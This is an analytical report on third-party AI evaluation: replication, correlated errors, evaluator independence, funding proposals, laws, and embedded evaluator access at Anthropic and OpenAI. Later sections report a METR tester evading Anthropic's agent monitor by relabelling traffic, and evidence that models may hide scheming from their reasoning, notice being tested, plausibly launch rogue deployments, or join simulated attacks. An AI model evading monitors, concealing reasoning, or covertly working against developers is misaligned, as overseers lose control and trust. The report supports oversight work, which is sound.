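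What replication offers is a way to check an alarm. Suppose 10% of models have the problem:

- After one alarm, the chance that the problem is real is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%.
- After two independent alarms, it is 94%.
- If both misses and false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, two alarms give only 67%.

A second test is most useful when someone is about to take an expensive step, such as cancelling a release, because of the first test's result. They can take cheap precautions without waiting for the second test. If the two teams' results differ, the teams have to find out whether the difference comes from the model or from their methods.

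### Why evaluators miss the same things

Correlated errors are mistakes that several evaluators tend to make together because they share methods, data, tools or funders. For example, if a shared benchmark has a wrong answer in its answer key or leaves out a route to harm, everyone who uses it repeats the mistake.

Shared tools can also lead evaluators to make the same errors. Hawk, METR's platform for running agent evaluations, is built on Inspect, AISI's testing software. Sharing software saves work and makes methods easier to compare, but a scoring bug in Inspect could affect both organisations' results. Evaluators also use language models to mark answers, and two models may accept the same bad answer.

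People's training also matters, because evaluators read the same papers and staff bring habits from previous employers. Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Funders can also influence which risks several organisations study. METR lists AISI among its funders, so the two are not fully independent of each other, though this doesn't show that the funding has caused a shared mistake.

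The best measurements are of language models rather than teams of people. In an early one, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a benchmark of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 gave wrong answers to the same 160 questions. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to each of these questions. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%.

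*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed three datasets, the largest covering 349 models, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is awkward for evaluators, who have good reason to pick the most accurate models as judges. Models that shared characteristics also made more similar mistakes, but some agreement had no obvious cause. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

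More recent evidence comes from a legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote among them got only 84.3% right, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

Some of this agreement may reflect faulty answer keys. If every good model chooses B and the key lists C, the key could be wrong. The models would then be making fewer errors than measured, but that would not help evaluators much, since everyone who relied on the key would still make the same mistake.

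These studies are direct evidence about using several models as judges, but weaker evidence about human teams. None of them measured how often two evaluators miss the same dangerous capability, and the correlation of 0.5 in the worked example is not an estimate of that rate.

A second team can try to reduce the overlap by writing its own risk model before reading the first team's, building a separate harness, and having people read a sample of the transcripts that a model has judged. Each step uses up some of the time saved by reusing the first team's work.

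The four assessors at OpenAI mainly increase coverage, since each has its own focus. Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Goodfire is analysing models' internal workings. Goodfire could test Apollo's conclusion by a very different method if it looked for internal signs of such behaviour, whether or not it found them. This kind of overlap is more useful than having people with the same tools repeat Apollo's tests.

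Broad coverage by one team has the opposite weakness. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Few evaluators could have covered so many companies, but a blind spot in METR's approach could have led it to miss the same problem at all four.

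### When nobody knows the probabilities

In practice, nobody knows whether a team has a 60% chance of finding a problem, and the correlation between two teams is even harder to estimate. To calculate the 60% figure, an evaluator would need to know how many problems exist, including those everyone has missed. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation sets only a lower bound on how badly a system could behave. Anka Reuel, the lead author of the social impacts study, told NPR that results become less certain as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a system or several interacting agents.

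Evaluators can roughly estimate what share of flaws a team misses by planting known problems in a copy of a model and counting how many the team finds, although planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. They can also compare two teams' findings, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking and releasing one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 8 in common. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 80% and a total of 12/0.8 = 15 flaws. The teams found 14 between them, so about one remains undetected.

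This method underestimates the number of flaws when two teams have the same blind spots, which is when evaluators most need a good estimate. The teams will find many of the same flaws, and the large overlap will make their work look more complete than it is. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. But evaluators could not make even this estimate without some replication, which is a reason to repeat a few tests in every area, including those where nobody suspects a mistake.

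The main lesson of the worked example doesn't depend on its particular numbers. A second team testing the same area adds only the problems it finds that the first team missed, while every problem it finds in an untested area is new. So if two areas are equally dangerous, equally likely to contain a problem, and equally easy and cheap to test, testing the new one is at least as good as repeating the first. Anyone who proposes a repeat should be able to say which of these conditions does not hold, or which decision depends on confirming the first result.

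The scale of the possible harm usually justifies testing a model's biological weapons capabilities twice. An attack could easily be more than five times as harmful as most of the problems that evaluators leave untested, so the American and British institutes had good reason to both test GPT-5's biological capabilities. Another study of offensive content in a popular chatbot would be much harder to justify, unless it carefully checked a result that somebody planned to act on.

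## What makes an evaluator independent

A second test is worth most when the people running it are free to contradict the developer and the first evaluator. Being outside the developer is not enough for that, because an outside organisation may still rely on the developer for model access, computing power or money. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, split independence into three parts:

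1. Freedom to judge and publish: the evaluator chooses its methods, interprets the results and reports them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the resources.
2. The ability to run and repeat tests.
3. The means to continue: funding, agreements and institutions that last long enough to assess the next model as well.

They consider all three necessary, since an evaluator can have one without the others. A university team using free credits can publish whatever it likes, but its work stops when the credits run out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, AISI took six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one that works on many kinds of harmful request. AISI was free to report the flaw, but when OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, AISI could not properly test the final version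 of the safeguards.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units in which developers measure model use). So it has no fee to lose by publishing unfavorable results, but it could still lose access.

An institute can contribute to an evaluation without being able to conduct one itself. In July 2025, the international network of government institutes ran a joint test of AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated the data into Kiswahili, helped label and analyse the results, and co-authored the report. But Singapore's institute ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform, and nothing in the public record indicates that Kenya could have rerun them by itself.

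### Who designs a test and who controls what it runs on

Adan and colleagues examine who holds power over an evaluation, on what terms evaluators get access to resources, whether those resources are adequate for the purpose, and how much independence results. They divide power into design authority, which covers what is tested, how, and what counts as a failure, and infrastructure authority, which is control of the computing power, data, money and model access that the evaluation uses.

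Design authority can be partial. Framework authority is the power to set the rules, such as which harms count and how to score answers, while content authority is the power to add tasks, data or languages within those rules. Kenya had content authority because it wrote tasks that others scored with their own tools.

Crossing the two kinds of power gives four configurations:

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
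|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study designed and analysed in Spain |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages, ran on credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of labelled tweets, using their own computers and paid cloud services |
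| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office ran cyber tests that other institutes had designed |

Each configuration needs a different remedy. The ultrasound study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so more computers would not have put the African hospitals in charge of the evaluation. They lacked the expertise and authority to conduct it. AfroBench's designers had both, but needed access that would last beyond one project.

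Similar questions arise when a developer hires an outside assessor. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a confirmatory assessment, the outsider checks how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the outsider applies independent methods. Even an honest and thorough confirmatory assessor has little say in the design, because the developer has already chosen in its framework which harms to look for.

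### What twelve African projects and three joint tests show

Adan and colleagues searched public documents on African AI evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

Four of the projects were extractive collaborations, five were dependent innovation and three were constrained independence. Only SAfriSenti and a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, paid for about 20 hours of computing with a foundation grant. Both teams controlled the design and the infrastructure. Teams that controlled only the design never had more than partial independence.

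Poverty could explain this, so the researchers also looked at the international network, whose members are mostly rich. They recorded what each of its ten member institutes did in three joint tests. This gave 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the third test.

In every test, the institutes that led also ran the models. Singapore and Britain ran models in all three tests. Australia ran them in two without leading either, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran them in one. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Canada is a rich country, so national income can't fully explain which institutes ran models.

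The division of work can also affect quality. In the July 2025 test, Kiswahili was among the languages for which automated scoring was least reliable, and the institute best placed to notice this had no control over the scoring tools.

The evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Adan and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so a link between independence and infrastructure authority is partly true by definition. The useful finding, that control of the design never made up for a lack of infrastructure, is based on only a handful of projects, and the coding of those projects is debatable. The paper says that free credits from a provider give a team partial infrastructure authority. It applies this rule to Lelapa AI, a South African company that used Microsoft credits, but codes AfroBench, which also ran on credits, as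 having no infrastructure authority.

Seven of the 29 joint-test records contain no documented role because the report on the first test named only its three leaders. Where the other 22 show no model run, there may have been one that the report left out. The records also don't show whether an institute wanted a different role. Canada, for example, may have preferred to specialise in language work.

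Neither of the two highly independent projects tested a leading company's closed model. Sunbird evaluated speech models it had trained itself, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing multilingual models. The sample therefore has no example of an evaluator that was highly independent of the company whose product it tested. Access to a closed model is a part of the infrastructure that its developer always controls. An evaluator with enough money can buy computing power, but it needs a contract or a law to secure that access.

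### The minimum conditions in AEF-1

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for a single outside evaluation, published in December 2025. Adan and colleagues summarise its operating conditions as follows:

- Access: the evaluator can at least put its own questions to the model freely, and ideally can examine the internals.
- Computing power: there is enough for repeated and exploratory testing.
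- Time: there is enough for a thorough assessment.
- Analytic autonomy: the evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

AEF-1, a standard that METR staff helped to write, also covers transparency about methods and conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member holds direct equity in it.

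These conditions cover an evaluator's freedom to judge and ability to run tests, but they do much less to ensure that it can continue its work. An evaluator could meet all of them and lose its access a month later. The conditions also assume that the evaluator already has access. Of the eight African projects that had an African evaluator and ran tests, none documented every condition, though Adan and colleagues note that few academic evaluations anywhere would. The two that came closest were short of money and did not depend on a provider's permission.

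Adan and colleagues object that the organisations that drafted such standards mostly had the necessary infrastructure already. The concern is fair, but relaxing the conditions would only let a poorly equipped evaluator call a weaker test independent, without helping it find more problems. Funding the computing power and access it lacks would be more useful.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about evaluators who work inside developers. The signatories ask that no leading AI company own or govern such an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. They also ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They cite AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and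 say that far more work is needed.

Philanthropy can fund an evaluation without developers' money, but it rarely provides secure long-term funding. In early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for work on evaluations and expected grants to typically range from $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years. Leading developers now release a model about every two months on average, according to figures cited by Kalkar and colleagues. A six-month grant would cover about three releases from one company.

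### Will an evaluator go easy on the developer that pays it?

The case against letting developers choose and pay their evaluators has four premises:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator and pays it.
2. The evaluator wants the developer to hire it again.
3. The developer prefers a favourable report and can take its business elsewhere.
4. People who rely on the report can't easily tell a lenient one from an accurate one.

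If all four are true, the evaluator gains by being lenient and seldom suffers for it. It can be lenient without lying, for example by choosing a narrower question, ending tests a little early, or describing an ambiguous result in reassuring terms.

Kalkar and colleagues take their main evidence from credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on these grades, and many securities backed by risky mortgages received the highest one. Those securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed. The US government had officially designated the agencies, but this did not protect investors while banks could still choose among them.

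The comparison shows how the incentive can work, but not how much of the error came from payment, since the agencies could also have been honestly wrong about house prices. Kalkar and colleagues' evidence of leniency comes from finance, not from cases in which an AI evaluator softened a report to keep a client.

AI developers nearly always choose their evaluators, but they don't always pay them. METR charges no fee, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs developers to cooperate with future evaluations. Adan and colleagues draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access.

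Evaluators currently depend less on repeat business than the rating agencies did, because they get more requests than they can handle and can replace a client they lose. The shortage of evaluators also makes it harder for a developer to shop around. Both protections will weaken if large consulting firms bring many more people into the market. These firms may also want to sell other services to the developers they evaluate, so they would have more to lose from a critical report. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They compare this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

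Leniency may be harder to spot in AI than it was in finance. Investors eventually learn whether a bond has defaulted. If an AI evaluator misses a dangerous capability, the mistake may go undiscovered for years, or until someone uses the capability. A lenient evaluator could therefore keep a good reputation for a long time.

### A proposal to take the choice away from developers

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system of independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Their basic idea is that developers should pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator or influencing the result. The system would work as follows:

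1. A law requires companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund, on a sliding scale that reflects the size and difficulty of the work.
2. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify for which kinds of work. A licence to evaluate classroom tutors, for example, would not cover cyberattacks.
3. Qualified organisations bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. The fund's administrators compare prices only among bids that meet the technical and security requirements.
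4. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules assigns the work. The company can object to a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The fund pays at agreed milestones, such as when the evaluator finishes collecting data, delivers its evidence and submits the final assessment. A favourable result earns no extra money, and neither does finding more failures.
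6. The oversight body reviews a mixture of random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations. It can order an evaluator to redo unsupported analysis at its own expense, suspend new assignments or withdraw the licence.

An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. Evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information. A protected reserve would pay for replication and retesting, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

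The system would do less to help any one evaluator keep operating. An organisation would still have to win one assignment after another, though from a committee instead of the developer. Adan and colleagues argue that such project funding is poorly suited to keeping a permanent team, building expertise and following models through successive updates. A few multi-year contracts would help, provided the committee could still end them for poor work.

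The fund's administrator would also be part of the oversight body but be governed separately. If that separation failed, the people who judge the quality of an evaluation could influence who gets paid for the next one. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the budget and an outside auditor to check the accounts every year. They have an interest in such a system, since all four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and it would probably create work for organisations like theirs.

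In a simpler version, companies would set up the fund voluntarily. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum bring its founding members together to provide the initial funding. That could start sooner because it needs no legislation. But companies that join voluntarily can stop paying. And because the Forum is the developers' own industry body, evaluators might still worry about offending it.

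### Cost, delay and scarce expertise

Cost is the least serious objection for the largest developers. A hypothetical $3 million annual assessment would take 0.6% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million. Kalkar and colleagues also want the system to cover small firms that build products on other companies' models, and the burden on those firms would be much heavier. Even a $300,000 assessment would take 6% of revenue from a firm earning $5 million. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the burden with the sliding scale and by requiring evaluation only for risky uses. For example, a model might need an evaluation if it is used to screen job applicants, but would not need one if it is used to draft emails.

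Delay is harder to deal with. If bidding takes two weeks, assignment one, testing four, and the company's response and any retesting another two, the process takes nine weeks, slightly longer than the average gap between a leading developer's releases. Each finding would apply only to the version tested, so it might arrive just as a new model replaced that version.

The committee could assign each developer an evaluator in advance, for a term of a year or two. This would save three weeks in this example, and the evaluator would already know the company's systems. However, people who work together for two years may become reluctant to embarrass each other. Rotating evaluators at the end of each term would reduce that risk, but only if another qualified team is available.

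Scarce expertise is the most serious of the three objections because the committee may often have no real choice of evaluator. There are few specialists, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of them share professional and social circles with developers' staff. If only two teams can assess a biological risk and one has a conflict, the committee can only choose the other. The new system would also need experts to license evaluators, review their work, certify their staff and settle disputes. Most would come from the same small field and would have less time to test models.

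Kalkar and colleagues propose phasing the system in, letting several organisations share an assignment, and spending part of the fund on training and new entrants. The assignment committee seems the best part to start with, because it stops developers from shopping around and needs far fewer people than a full set of certification and validation bodies. An even smaller first step could follow British financial regulation, where the Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays.

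### What the law requires

No law in force in October 2026 used the full arrangement. The main rules and proposals differ on whether developers must use an outside evaluator and on who decides which evaluators qualify.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Must a developer use an outsider? | Who decides which outsiders qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, though signing the code is voluntary | Companies that sign the code must, with exceptions | The developer, or the EU AI Office when it appoints experts |
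| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer, within limits set by the law |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | Applies to AI auditors, who must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Would require it every six months for very large developers | The Department of Commerce would license them |

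The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their general-purpose models if the models pose systemic risk. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) points out that the EU AI Office can also run evaluations itself or have qualified independent experts do so on its behalf. In either case, the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.

Under the code of practice, which companies can sign as a way to comply with the Act, qualified outsiders should also evaluate these models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception allows for the shortage of experts, but it can leave a model without an outside test. The code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators and leaves much of the detail open.

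Illinois has the strictest American requirement. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois was the first state to also require an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement covers companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

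The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer select and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the results. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of advanced models. These rules forbid the most obvious ways of buying a good report, but an auditor may still want to please the developer so that it gets hired again.

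The audit is also narrower than an evaluation of the model. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report on new models. The auditor must see all materials reasonably necessary for this and describe any material deviations. But the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so it keeps most of the design authority. A company could faithfully follow a weak framework and receive a clean report.

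The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered.

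California's SB 813 creates an official designation for verification organisations but doesn't oblige any developer to hire one. Kalkar and colleagues report that an organisation can obtain the designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, and that those wanting to act as verification organisations must have it by 2028. The designation could still be useful outside California, since a developer choosing an Illinois auditor might prefer one that California has approved. But it would not prevent developers from shopping around, as happened with officially designated rating agencies.

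The federal FRONTIER AI Act would require developers to undergo assessment and would license the assessors. If Congress passed it, developers might be able to follow it instead of the Illinois act, which allows this when state officials decide that a federal law's audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Under a separate federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, licensed organisations would also audit developers twice a year, but the act would override some state AI laws. It would protect the auditors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would make it safer for them to publish unwelcome findings, but harder for anyone harmed by a careless audit to hold them responsible.

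## What evaluators inside AI companies may see and publish

Laws that require outside evaluation leave the developer and the evaluator to negotiate most of the details of access. Since September 2026, companies have talked about giving evaluators "employee-like" access, but that phrase covers several separate permissions, and a developer can grant some without the others. An evaluator might see:

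- outputs, meaning what the model writes or does when the evaluator gives it a task
- model internals, meaning the numbers that training has set and the activity they produce while the model works
- training records, including the tasks and rewards the developer used and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training
- the company at work, meaning its staff, its documents, and the systems that run and monitor its models

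A week before launch, an evaluator can still test the finished model but has little time to trace a problem back through its training. Permission to publish also varies. Some evaluators need the developer's approval, some can publish but must accept redactions, and some can also tell readers what they think of the redactions.

In METR's work with Anthropic, these permissions grew at different times. For a review in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The next year, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published its opinion of the redactions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, METR could also read the internal models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

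### A question that outputs cannot settle

Suppose an evaluator checks a thousand of a model's transcripts, including the chains of thought, for signs that it would secretly work against its developer, and finds none. The model may never have had this tendency, or it may have acquired it in training and then learned to keep it out of its written reasoning because training rewarded reasoning that looked good.

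*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, collects evidence that makes the second history plausible. Because of a technical error at Anthropic, rewards in 8% of training episodes depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model remarked on being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Apollo Research has warned that scheming can increase during training and then no longer be visible in the released model.

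More transcripts would not help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training hid the tendency. If a model with a hidden tendency produces clean transcripts exactly as often as a harmless one, the chance stays at 10% however many clean transcripts the evaluator reads. Now suppose the evaluator can examine checkpoints, and that doing so reveals warning signs in 70% of models with a hidden tendency and 5% of models that never had it. If the evaluator finds signs, the chance of a hidden tendency rises to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.045), or about 61%. If not, it falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.855), or about 3%.

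Real models are unlikely to hide a tendency this perfectly, and a better test of outputs sometimes reveals what a weaker one misses. For example, Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, but the model showed a strong propensity to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. However, when a model passes its tests, an evaluator who sees only outputs can't tell whether the model is harmless or nobody has tried the right test yet.

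### Why put evaluators in the building?

Charnock and colleagues prefer that evaluators study checkpoints at the developer's offices rather than remotely, mainly for security. Remote access exposes passwords and access keys over the internet, and a thief might be able to use them to copy the model or remove its safety controls. On site, evaluators can work on the developer's laptops in its rooms, so the developer can safely show them more.

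They also argue that some risks depend on systems that are hard for an outsider to copy. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors AI agents working inside the company. The software monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitors ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw was in the monitoring system, so testing the model alone would never have revealed it.

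The investigation of the Hugging Face attack that July shows the difficulties evaluators face when they arrive after an incident. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to analyze, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 and were often unreliable. They could not query the model involved, and they estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. Evaluators already working at OpenAI would have known the systems and had their legal agreements in place.

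Most of these benefits come from access rather than from working on site, as Charnock and colleagues largely acknowledge. An evaluator who works on site but can see only a few selected files gains little beyond better security for those files.

Developers may hesitate to let evaluators in because they could overhear trade secrets and later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues propose managing this risk with supervision, restrictions on taking notes off site, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. They suggest that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to join a rival without waiting.

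The legal risk is harder to remove. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also demand an evaluator's notes. While embedding remains voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in takes on risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will mostly have to accept these risks, since an assessment that could never embarrass the company would provide no assurance. That is right, but it is a better argument for making assessments compulsory than for expecting developers to volunteer.

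### Seven choices to make before an assessment starts

Charnock and colleagues organise the rest of their paper around seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle. They focus on risks from AI that developers use internally, often with fewer restrictions than the public versions.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | All three at a minimum |
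| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Until continuous assessment is feasible, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
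| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board or another oversight body; a government body | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if the problem remains |

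The recommendation on length would require the most staff. Keeping six people at each of five developers would take 30 evaluators, possibly more than METR's entire staff in January 2026. Charnock and colleagues would also have non-embedded staff review the findings periodically, to guard against evaluators growing too close to their hosts. They accept these drawbacks because monitoring systems and internal models change so often that a three-week review soon goes out of date.

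Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of a report. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the public would then see mostly the favourable reports. The damage would be smaller if the evaluator could still publish the assessment's purpose and dates, because readers could treat a missing report as a bad sign. Charnock and colleagues don't include the clause in their recommendations. They want developers to have narrow redaction rights. Evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

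Escalation has received less attention than access. METR's public report on its Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had declined to fix the flaws. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious ones, so nobody needed such a procedure during the pilot. An evaluator and a company need to agree, before any dispute, on whom the evaluator can contact if the company ignores a serious flaw for a month.

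### What companies have promised, and what evaluators asked for

Three standards date from September 2026, and they ask for very different amounts of access.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Six days later came the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Besides the conditions on ownership, business ties, pay and retaliation, the letter has several about access and publication:

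- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.
- They should be able to talk to the company's board without a filter.
- They should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
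- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.

Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper co-wrote the GovAI paper and also signed the letter, so the agreement between the paper and the letter is not independent support for either.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, is much weaker. It is voluntary, and CNBC quotes it as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC noted that nobody had settled who would fund these evaluators, how much access they would get or to whom they would report. A company could follow the Accord and still allow only a narrow review, far short of what Altman promised.

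### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October 2026. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access.

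Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the highest tier also get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to the middle tier's.

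METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Its six researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), citing the company's post, reports that Anthropic's employees can share other information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

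Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

SecureBio, the biology specialist, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. According to Infobae, Anthropic sets four conditions for outside evaluators of the most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio does not meet the last condition as long as it needs approval to publish.

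Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator. Reuters reports that the planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. But Accenture is Anthropic's commercial partner in their planned investment in AI safety, so on any ordinary reading it fails the open letter's condition on business ties. Faculty's engineers may still find real flaws, which Anthropic can fix whoever reports them. However, a report from Faculty that finds no flaws should persuade outsiders less than one from METR.

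Anthropic compares its system to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar daily access but lacks the regulators' authority. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't decline its examiners or choose which agency sends them.

### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, each with a quite different assignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors would receive some of the internal resources that its researchers have, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed.

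Apollo Research has the broadest access. Its team of six has four months to look for models that covertly work against OpenAI. It can examine selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and behaviour that monitoring systems have flagged. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

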